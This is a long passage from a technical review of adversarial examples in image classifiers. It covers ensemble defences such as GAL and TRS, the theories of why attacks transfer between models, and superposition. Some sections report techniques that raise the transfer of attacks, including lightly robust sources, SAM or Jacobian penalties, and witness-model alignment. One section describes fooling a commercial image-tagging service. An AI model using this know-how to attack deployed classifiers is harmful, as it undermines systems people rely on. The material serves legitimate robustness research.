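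In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues retested GAL on ensembles of ResNet-20 networks, using projected gradient descent with full access to every member. On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, a 50-step attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 4.1%, and a 1,000-step attack reduced it to 1.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01, the corresponding accuracies were 8.3% and 7.8%. Yang and colleagues attributed the better results in the original evaluation to attacks that stopped too early.

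These attacks use the gradients of the whole ensemble, so they do not test transfer. Yang and colleagues also tested transfer by crafting adversarial examples on three ordinary ensembles and using them against each target ensemble. They made 18 attempts per image and counted the target as wrong on an image if any attempt fooled it. The table gives each target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack and under a direct 50-step attack. TRS is their own training method, described below.

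| Target ensemble | Unaltered images | Transferred, 0.01 | Transferred, 0.04 | Transferred, 0.07 | Direct, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| GAL | 88.3% | 74.6% | 22.0% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 50.5% |

At a budget of 0.01, GAL raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 10.0% to 74.6%, but a direct attack fooled the ensemble on nearly every image. The gap was wider on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, where accuracy was 96.8% under the transferred attack and 4.1% under the direct one. GAL therefore made transfer much harder without making the networks hard to fool directly, which is good evidence that pushing gradients apart changes transfer.

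The penalty compares only the ensemble's members with one another, yet it also affects attacks crafted on other models. One conjecture is that if ordinary training gives all networks similar gradients, members that must have dissimilar gradients cannot all keep the shared direction, so some end up unlike the attacker's models. Other effects of the penalty could also contribute, since GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about six percentage points.

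The protection also disappears as the budget grows. Yang and colleagues crafted attacks on each member of an ensemble and tested them on the others, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. Attacks on one member of a GAL ensemble still fooled the others. Transfer between members was low only for TRS and DVERGE, a rival method that trains each member on examples crafted against the others. A difference in gradients at the original image matters most for short steps, as it did for Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks.

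### How a network can satisfy the penalty cheaply

A penalty on the gradient at the training images need not change the loss by much anywhere. Suppose two models' losses rise with slope 1 in the same direction, so their gradients are identical. If each loss gains a fine ripple along a perpendicular direction, with slope +1 at the image for one model and −1 for the other, the gradients become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. With a wavelength of 0.01, the ripples are only about 0.0016 high, so the two losses never differ by more than about 0.003 and the decision boundaries hardly move.

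A long step along the first model's gradient is at 45 degrees to the shared slope. To first order, this step does not change the second model's loss. Over many wavelengths, however, the ripples cancel out, and both losses rise about 71% as much as they would along the shared slope. This is the same failure as in the zigzag boundaries of the last section, but here training itself could produce it, because adding a ripple at each training image is an easy way to lower the cosine.

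A penalty on the length of the gradient at the image has a similar loophole. The function x − sin(kx)/k has zero slope at x = 0 but an average slope of 1. A network's loss could ripple in this way around each training image, so that its gradient is tiny at the image but the loss still rises steeply over the distance an attack covers.

TRS closes this loophole by penalising the largest gradients near each image. For two models with losses J₁ and J₂, the added loss is

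a |cos(g₁, g₂)| + b max ( ‖∇J₁(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇J₂(x̂)‖₂ ),

where a and b are weights and the maximum is over all inputs x̂ within an l-infinity distance δ of the training image. Six steps of gradient ascent find an approximate maximum, and δ grows during training. The absolute value in the first term rewards perpendicular gradients and discourages opposite ones, which Yang and colleagues thought would make the models contradict each other.

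### Which part of TRS does the work?

Yang and colleagues trained versions of TRS with parts of the loss removed. The table gives accuracy under direct attacks on the whole ensemble, with l-infinity budgets in the column headings.

| Training penalty | MNIST, 50 steps, 0.1 | MNIST, 50 steps, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 50 steps, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 50 steps, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, one step, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
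| Cosine only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Cosine and gradient length at the image | 73.4% | 30.2% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 25.9% |
| Largest nearby gradients only | – | 80.7% | – | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Full TRS | 93.0% | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% | 24.9% |

The cosine penalty alone gave no protection against 50-step attacks but the best protection against the one-step attack on CIFAR-10. One would expect this if the penalty had changed the gradients at the images but not those at nearby points, which only the longer attacks use.

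Even a perfect cosine penalty would give limited protection against a direct attack on the ensemble. If an ensemble has three members with perpendicular gradients of equal length, a single l2 step can achieve 58% of the full increase on each, as the last section showed. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation only about 1.7 times as large as for one member. The 0.0% entries are poor evidence that gradient similarity has no effect on transfer, because a direct attack doesn't require transfer.

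The third row shows that most of the gain under direct attack comes from the penalty on nearby gradients. Without any cosine term, this penalty accounts for 80.7 of the 85.1 points on MNIST and 13.8 of the 15.1 on CIFAR-10. It makes each model harder to fool on its own, without comparing the models' gradient directions, because a model's loss can rise over a step by at most the step's length times the largest gradient length along the way. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 on an MNIST digit allows an l2 length of at most 2.8. If no gradient along the way is longer than 0.2, the loss rises by at most 0.56, so a digit to which the model gave 99% confidence keeps at least 56%. Yang and colleagues call this term a smoothness loss, but it limits the gradient's size directly and its rate of change only indirectly.

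Their tests of other settings also suggest that the cosine term matters little for direct attacks. On MNIST they trained TRS with eight combinations of the two weights and the final radius δ. Accuracy at a budget of 0.15 ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%, and the ablation uses the best combination. Five of the eight did worse than the nearby-gradient penalty alone, which reached 80.7%. Increasing the weight of the cosine term fivefold barely changed average accuracy, which was 72.8% compared with 71.9%. But accuracy fell from 85.1% to 70.1% when training used one step instead of six to search for the largest nearby gradients.

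Yang and colleagues also compared TRS with ordinary adversarial training, in which they trained an ensemble of three CIFAR-10 networks on examples with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03. Under a 50-step attack with a budget of 0.01, this ensemble still classified correctly 88.4% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with about 58% for TRS alone. Adding TRS to adversarial training raised the figure to 90.7%, but at a budget of 0.02 it raised it only from 76.1% to 76.6%. The combination had a large advantage in one case, under transferred attacks on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, twice the budget used in the adversarial training. There it still classified 98.5% of the digits correctly, compared with 8.1% for adversarial training alone.

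TRS reduced transfer between its members for perturbations large enough to fool a member directly. But the reduction could come from the shorter gradients, and the cosine term added little elsewhere. TRS is therefore weaker evidence than GAL about the effect of gradient similarity, though it is the better defence.

### Why does a little robustness help an attacker?

Experiments on attacks have the opposite aim, which is to find a source model whose examples transfer widely. Zhang and colleagues studied the "little robustness" effect, in which a source adversarially trained with small perturbations produces more transferable examples than an ordinary source, but the advantage shrinks and then disappears as the training perturbations grow. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

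They explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. As the training perturbations grew, the curvature of the source's loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off, while the cosine between its gradients and those of ordinary targets kept falling. Light adversarial training therefore made the source much smoother with only a small drop in similarity, while heavy training reduced similarity further and added almost no smoothness.

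To explain the gain in smoothness, they wrote the adversarial training loss as the ordinary loss plus the largest increase in loss that a perturbation within the budget ε can cause. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, that increase is about σε²/2, where σ is the strongest curvature, so training penalises curvature. This assumption is awkward because the gradient is zero at a local minimum, which leaves no gradient direction to compare between models. At an ordinary image, the increase also includes ε times the gradient's length, so adversarial training must shorten gradients as well as reduce curvature.

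They proposed that similarity falls because training on altered images teaches the source a different data distribution from the target's. They tested this with common ways of altering training data, including label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability to the wrong classes, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels. Both lowered the cosine similarity sharply, and methods that change the labels lowered it more than Cutout, which only masks part of the image.

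They also tried penalties that don't change the training data. One penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, and another penalises the input derivatives of all output scores (the Jacobian). They tried SAM too, an optimiser that favours weights whose neighbours have a low loss. The table gives the average gradient cosine and the success rate of untargeted attacks at two l-infinity budgets, for ResNet-18 sources and ordinary VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. The ranges for label smoothing and CutMix cover a mild and a strong version of each.

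| Training of the source | Cosine with target | Success, 4/255 | Success, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42% | 71% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 28–29% | 45–47% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 11–21% | 16–38% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 56% | 93% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 66% | 91% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64% | 94% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70% | 97% |

Two rows come close to a controlled experiment. The loss-gradient penalty left the cosine unchanged but raised the success rate at 8/255 from 71% to 93%, so something other than the cosine at the original image must have improved transfer, and smoothness is the obvious candidate. Label smoothing also made the source smoother, but it cut the cosine by two thirds and transfer fell. A loss of smoothness cannot explain that drop, so the likely cause is the lower similarity or something that changes along with it.

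The relative importance of gradient similarity and smoothness depended on the budget. Across the sources that Zhang and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10, the correlation between gradient cosine similarity and success against a ResNet-50 target fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The other three targets followed the same trend. This makes sense, because a longer step leaves the region where the original gradient is a good guide, unless the source is smooth. On ImageNette, similarity had the stronger correlation at every budget. Together, the two factors accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in success, depending on the dataset, target and budget.

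Light adversarial training itself follows this pattern. On CIFAR-10, it raised attack success against VGG-16 from 71% to 83% at 8/255, but lowered success against DenseNet-121 from 71% to 65% at 4/255, where similarity matters more. On ImageNette at 16/255, it raised success against VGG-16 from 62% to 97%.

A higher cosine does not always bring more transfer. When the target was a VGG-16 trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, a Mixup source had a cosine of 0.160 with it and an ordinary source had 0.038. But the Mixup source's examples fooled the target only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary source's, presumably because Mixup makes a poor source in other respects. Smoothness alone is no more reliable as a predictor. SAM smooths models less than the two input penalties do, but on CIFAR-10 it beat each of them in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons.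 On ImageNette it lost to the loss-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 and to the Jacobian penalty in all 12.

### Copying another model's predictions

An attacker who cannot inspect a target cannot train a source to match its gradients, but can make the source imitate another model and hope that it comes to resemble models in general. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet sources this way in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*. Their "model alignment" means matching predictions rather than gradients. For one pass through the training data, they adjusted the source to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between its output and that of a separately trained "witness" model.

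They tested 1,000 images that the source and target models both classified correctly and that direct attacks could make each model misclassify. The table gives the transfer rates of 20-step attacks from a ResNet-50 source, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Witness | VGG-19 target | DenseNet-121 target | Vision transformer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original source) | 43% | 51% | 19% |
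| ResNet-50 | 50% | 60% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | 68% | 78% | 20% |
| Vision transformer | 33% | 38% | 18% |

Using a second ResNet-50 as the witness helped somewhat, and using the smaller ResNet-18 helped far more. Matching a vision transformer made the source's attacks transfer less well, even to a transformer of the same architecture as the witness. In the other direction, a transformer source fine-tuned to match a ResNet-50 fooled another transformer of its own architecture 80% of the time, up from 51% before fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks find it harder to learn a transformer's features than transformers do to learn theirs, and that small witnesses help because they have less capacity for details that other models do not learn.

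Fine-tuning also made the source smoother. For a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 witness, the average length of the input gradient fell from 0.056 to 0.032 on unaltered images and from 0.453 to 0.171 on adversarial ones. Training on another network's probabilities is known to have this effect, and the added smoothness could contribute to the gain in transfer. The content of the predictions must matter too, because a transformer witness also supplies probabilities instead of hard labels, yet it reduced transfer.

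Label smoothing, which hurt transfer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, supports the same conclusion. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the wrong classes, whereas a witness gives more of it to the classes that the image resembles. The attacker probably needs this information about which other classes are nearby. Liang and colleagues' theorem in the last section showed that matching outputs does not guarantee matching gradients, so the improvement need not come through gradient cosine similarity.

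Fine-tuning appears to have taught the source model something new. Attacks on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 alone fooled VGG-19 91% of the time, while attacks on an ensemble of the original ResNet-50 and the ResNet-18 fooled it 76% of the time. If fine-tuning had only pooled the two models' gradients, attacks on the ensemble should have worked about as well.

### Changing the target instead

The experiments so far either modify an ensemble to resist attack or improve the source. *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, from November 2025, changes only the target's training settings. The targets are CIFAR-10 networks from the ResNet family. The attacker uses ten source models with various architectures and default settings, and runs the sequential ensemble attack of Chen and colleagues with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The study also runs a query attack, which uses no source model. It sends altered images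 to the target and observes the output probabilities, with up to 500 queries per attack.

At the default learning rate of 0.1, a single target network had 95% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under the transferred attack. At 0.0001, it had 83% on unaltered images and 48% under the transferred attack, but its accuracy under the query attack fell from 26% to 13%. Its resistance to transferred examples therefore cannot come from general robustness, because the lower learning rate made it easier to fool directly.

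The proposed explanation is that a low learning rate leaves a network with a less smooth loss and gradients less similar to those of the sources. This seems to contradict TRS, in which smoother models resist transfer, and the study's theory does not resolve the conflict. Its proposition is that a less smooth target lowers the upper bound on transfer, but in its formula, as in the theorem it adapts, greater curvature (less smoothness) raises the bound.

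The two experiments can both be right because they change different things. TRS shortens the gradients near the image, which weakens every attack. A low learning rate makes the target's loss vary differently from that of the default models the attacker uses, which weakens only attacks that depend on similarity between the two. This defence may be fragile, since an attacker could also train sources at a low learning rate. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources were better than ordinary ones against adversarially trained targets (77% compared with 51%).

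Splitting the training data separated transfer from direct vulnerability more clearly. The study compared two ensembles of seven networks at the default learning rate. Each network in the first ensemble trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, and each network in the second trained on a different seventh of it. Under the transferred attack, accuracy was 0% for the first ensemble and 63% for the second. Under the query attack, it was 40% and 41%. Splitting the data also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96% to 86%. The study attributes the protection against transfer to lower gradient similarity among the networks, which trained on different images and reached sharper minima. The result shows that transfer can be reduced without reducing direct vulnerability. It doesn't show that lower gradient similarity alone caused the reduction, because the smaller training sets also left each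 network less accurate than the attacker's source networks.

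## Why do different models share adversarial directions?

Training networks on separate parts of the data reduces transfer between them without making them harder to fool directly. The data and the training method therefore seem to influence which adversarial directions models share, but researchers disagree about how.

One explanation is that the training data contain faint patterns that predict the class, and separately trained models learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that alters those shared patterns therefore fools all of the models. The rival explanation is that images have so many dimensions that every classifier's boundary passes close to every image. Each model then has a large set of perturbations that fool it, and these sets overlap even if the models have learned no faint patterns in common.

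| Test | Shared patterns in the data | Small margins alone |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model on images whose labels match only the perturbations, then test it on ordinary images | Well above chance | Chance |
| Compare the wrong answers of two models that the same example fools | Often the same, even for unrelated classes | The same mainly where classes look alike |
| Compare models that learned from the same images in different ways | Less transfer between different training methods | Transfer depends only on how fragile each model is |

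### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the idea of shared patterns precise. They considered two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

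E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is also robust if the correlation survives when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every input:

E[min over r of y f(x + r)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is correlated with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Ilyas and colleagues argued that two models trained on samples from the same distribution will therefore rely on similar non-robust features.

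"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also analyses a case in which each class is a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The most likely class of an input x is the sign of x · Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, the weight on direction i is μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation. Suppose the class means are ±1 along a coarse direction with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.1 along a fine direction with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. An input at the mean of the positive class has a score of 1 + 4 = 5, and a step of 0.125 along the fine direction reduces it to zero. If the classifier used only the coarse direction, reducing the score to zero would take a step of 1.

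Any model trained on enough data will learn a weight near 40 for the fine direction, so this step transfers. If the fine direction carried no information about the class, its correct weight would be zero. A model that estimated the weight from 100 inputs would still typically get about 2 or −2 by chance, and another model's weight would be as likely to have the opposite sign as the same one. Both models would be fragile, but they would not reliably share adversarial examples. The tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described could arise from informative directions or from chance, but only tilts along informative directions would explain transfer.

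### Training on mislabelled images

To test whether perturbations carry real information about classes, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels matched only the perturbations. For each image they chose a class t, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as t, and stored the altered image with the label t. A person would see, for example, a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images in the usual way and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images with their true labels.

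For both CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, they chose t either at random or by a fixed rule that always replaced a given class with the same other class.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

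Guessing would give 10% or 11%, so the new networks had learned something about real images from the perturbations. The fixed rule is a harder test than random labels. If the rule relabels dogs as cats, a network that learned from the visible animals would call every real dog a cat, so correct answers must come from the perturbations. With random labels, some accuracy may come from perturbations that slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cited Gabriel Goh, who measured this "leakage" and found that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

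Goh also pointed out that mixing a robust signal with a useless one can produce a feature that fits the definition of non-robust. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, where x₁ is +1 or −1 depending on the class and x₂ is tiny random noise. The feature x₁ + 10x₂ predicts the class, and changing x₂ by about 0.1 flips the feature's sign, yet x₂ has nothing to do with the class. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks trained on perturbations of this sort would not have worked on ordinary images.

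Their reply holds for the fixed rule but not always for random labels. Every perturbation moves the input along the direction (1, 10), towards the new label. With random labels, a classifier that uses this direction as its weights classifies ordinary inputs perfectly. When the fixed rule swaps the labels, x₁ still has the sign of the old class, so any weight learned for it has the wrong sign, and the classifier can do no better than chance on ordinary inputs. The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule is therefore stronger evidence of useful non-robust features than the 63.3% under random labels.

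The size of the effect varies. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and obtained 46.8% accuracy with random labels and 21.9% with a fixed rule. Both are above chance, but the second is half the figure from the original experiment.

### Does learning from perturbations predict transfer?

Ilyas and colleagues connected the relabelling experiment to transfer by training five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on ordinary test images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on ordinary data. One would expect this if transfer requires the target to use the same non-robust features as the source.

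The result is based on five architectures and does not fully distinguish between the explanations. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 for any reason will respond to similar directions, so it will learn more easily from perturbations along those directions and be easier to fool with them. Still, small margins alone do not explain why what the new networks learned from the perturbations also worked on real images.

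The same paper reports a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who in 2019 constructed adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer. A network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs" of one model, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted that fragility can have causes other than non-robust features. They also saw the result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer also failed to teach the network anything useful.

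### Fine details of visible features

Non-robust features could be accidental regularities of a dataset, or small parts of the features that people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Springer and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the test images to contain only robust features. For each test image, they adjusted a randomly chosen image until the last layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. They then ran the rebuilt images through networks trained only on relabelled perturbations.

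These networks classified the rebuilt images above chance, which they should not have done if non-robust features were unrelated to visible ones. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random new labels classified 21% to 23% of the images correctly, and those trained with labels assigned by a fixed rule classified 11% to 14%. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, the fixed-rule networks reached 22% to 24%, about twice the chance level. These accuracies are low, but the fixed rule should push a network below chance on visible features, so some of what the networks learned from the perturbations must overlap with visible features.

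This overlap predicts that robust networks should be good source models, because their perturbations have to alter larger patterns, which contain the small details ordinary networks rely on. Springer and colleagues found that robust networks were better sources than ordinary ones for both untargeted and targeted attacks. But this result also fits other explanations. Zhang and colleagues attributed the advantage of lightly robust sources to their smoother loss.

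### Do other training methods learn the same features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, which trains networks to predict labels. They built one CIFAR-10 training set from the non-robust features of an ordinary network and another from the robust features of an adversarially trained network. They trained networks on each set with supervised learning and with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning (recognising altered versions of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing noise).

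Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's learned representation and divided its test accuracy by the accuracy reached when training on natural images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, while guessing would give a little over 0.1. For supervised learning alone, the corresponding ratios from Ilyas and colleagues were 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, like a meaningless mark that a classifier learns to associate with a label.

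Adversarial examples transferred well among a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. In a related test with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, an attack that raised the supervised loss had little effect on the contrastive loss, and vice versa.

These results weaken the idea that non-robust features belong to the data alone, but not the idea that transfer depends on shared features. Networks trained for different objectives would learn different features and so share fewer adversarial directions. Small margins alone do not explain the pattern, since networks trained without labels were also easy to fool directly. Hwang and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet models found a large effect of training regime, which also suggests that the features networks share depend on how they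 are trained.

Li and colleagues also rechecked a claim that a model's fragility depends only on its training data. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks. The best such network classified only 19% of images correctly under an l2 budget of 0.5. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore leaves much of the fragility in place.

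### Do fooled models give the same wrong answer?

If a perturbation works by adding features of another class, every model that uses those features should give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues found frequent agreement on MNIST, but with only ten classes, models often agree by chance. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so if errors were spread evenly, two models would choose the same wrong class about 0.1% of the time.

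Liu and colleagues made untargeted multi-step examples on VGG-16, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 per colour value. For each pair of networks, they counted how often the two wrong labels matched among the examples both misclassified.

| Pair of networks | Same wrong label |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 (the source) and each other network | 17–23% |
| GoogLeNet and each ResNet | 13–20% |
| Two ResNets | 29–40% |

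All these rates are far above the 0.1% expected if errors were spread evenly across classes, but that is a poor baseline because two networks that fail on a damaged picture of a sled dog may both mistake it for the same similar breed without sharing an adversarial direction.

The ResNets also agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the source model, VGG-16. If the examples worked by adding features of the class that VGG-16 predicted, one would expect VGG-16's prediction to be the most common. The feature explanation can account for this result, because a perturbation changes many features at once, and networks that weigh them differently will make different predictions. But since the explanation allows for models making either the same mistakes or different ones, neither outcome gives it much support.

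Targeted attacks are a clearer test because the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. Liu and colleagues chose labels whose meaning was far from the true one, so visual similarity between the classes could not explain a match. Random noise never produced the chosen label, but examples crafted on four networks together caused a fifth to predict it on up to 46% of images. Overlap between the sets of perturbations that cause errors in each network does not explain why the fifth predicted that label out of 1,000.

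Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. They judged that 18% of the targeted examples crafted on four networks received tags close in meaning to the chosen label, compared with 2% of those crafted on VGG-16 alone. For example, they altered a picture of rose hips with "stupa", a Buddhist monument, as the chosen label, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The perturbation must have contained something that Clarifai's model also associates with such monuments. However, the perturbations crafted on four networks were large enough to see easily, so the shared features may be robust.

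### When features interfere

In the accounts so far, the fragile patterns are in the data. Another possibility is that fragility comes from the way a network stores features. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and let aᵢ be how strongly an input activates it. The network's internal state is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and reading feature j from it gives

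vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summing over i ≠ j.

Interference from other features is usually small, because an ordinary input activates few of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that a network can also learn a negative bias that suppresses weak false activations. But an attacker can make many small contributions add up. If 100 features each have a cosine of 0.05 with feature j, changing each of their activations by 0.1 in the direction that helps the attack shifts the reading of j by 0.5. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by 0.05.

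Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on small networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), a revised version of the 2025 superposition paper mentioned in the discussion of linearity. Each input has a block of numbers for each of k classes, and the true class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network compresses the input to m dimensions by multiplying it by a matrix W_e, then scores each class c by taking the dot product of the result with a vector w_c. Because the true class can always be computed from the input, the researchers could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class.

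To make the network prefer class b to class a, the attacker needs to raise

(w_b − w_a) · W_e(x + r).

The best perturbation r of a given l2 length points along this expression's gradient, W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a). The attack therefore changes each input number in proportion to the dot product of that number's direction with w_b − w_a, even if the number belongs to neither class.

A three-class network with m = 2 shows the effect. The directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the direction for class 3 is (1, −1)/√2. The network reads each class along the same direction in which it stores it. The input (0.5, 0.6, 0) belongs to class 2, which the network scores highest. If the third number is raised to 0.2, the true class is still class 2, but the network scores class 1 at 0.64 and class 2 at 0.46. If the direction for class 3 were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the third number would raise both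 scores equally, so it would not help an attacker swap the ranking of classes 1 and 2.

With an l2 budget of 0.2, perturbations from projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula. This match is expected because the network is linear. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so gradient descent would follow it whether or not features interfered. The comparison between network widths is more informative. When m equalled k, so that every class could have its own perpendicular direction, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With eight classes in two dimensions, the network withstood the attack on only 11% of inputs.

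### Can superposition explain transfer?

Rotating all of a network's internal directions together does not change the angles between them, so it does not change the best attack. Two networks therefore share adversarial directions if their feature arrangements differ only by a rotation. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs for different classes occurred together, and trained networks from different random starts on each kind of data.

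| Training data | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Inputs for different classes occur independently | 5% |
| Inputs for pairs of classes occur together | 33% |
| Inputs for neighbouring classes in a ring occur together | 98% |

Networks trained on correlated data reached similar arrangements, while those trained on independent data could each reach a different one. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can therefore both be fragile without adversarial examples transferring between them. This is good evidence that small margins are not enough for transfer, at least in these networks.

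The result is harder to use against Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. If inputs for neighbouring classes often occur together, evidence for one class is also weak evidence for its neighbour. The correlations that align the networks' arrangements therefore also create a weakly predictive, easily reversed feature, which is the kind their explanation relies on.

An independent replication in August 2026 reproduced the main toy-model findings, including that transfer rises with correlation, although many magnitudes differed. For example, with four classes per dimension and m = 2, its networks withstood attacks on 19% of inputs, compared with 11% in the original. It also found that when the network had too few dimensions, features that occurred together collapsed onto the same direction rather than becoming perpendicular. This complicates the explanation of how networks arrange features, but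 not the explanation of transfer, which requires only that different networks arrange them alike.

The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification layer of vision transformers and attacked them with an l-infinity budget of 2/255. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the angles between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Networks trained from different random initializations arranged their class directions similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. A shared arrangement should help attacks transfer, but the transfer rates above were measured only in the toy networks.

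Widening the final layer barely reduced the transformers' fragility. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Crowding in the final layer therefore cannot be the main reason these transformers are fragile. Crowding in earlier layers might be, but testing this would require identifying the features there. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

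### Geometry without shared features

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that adversarial perturbations need not contain any feature of the wrong class. In this account, real images lie on a surface in the space of all possible images, and training leaves the decision boundary very close to that surface, with shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. An attacker can move an image a short distance off the surface and across the boundary, to a "pseudo-image" that the network misclassifies. This would explain why the perturbation looks like noise instead of the other class.

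The picture doesn't explain why two networks would place their boundaries along the same directions. A sheet in three dimensions has only one perpendicular direction, so any two networks would share it. But the surface for a CIFAR-10 class has roughly 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, which leaves about 3,050 perpendicular directions. The picture is also hard to reconcile with the fixed-rule relabelling experiment, in which the perturbations taught a new network to recognise real images.

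Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, blamed the size of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. They called the set of all inputs to which a network gives a class more than 90% probability its perceptual manifold. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 90%. They measured its dimension with the participation ratio,

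(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular axes. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis, and equals the number of axes if the variation is the same along each.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. Salvatore and colleagues argued that a perceptual manifold this large passes close to every image, so a small step from any image reaches any class. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower ratios were more robust to l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, and random images were farther from their perceptual manifolds. Even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250.

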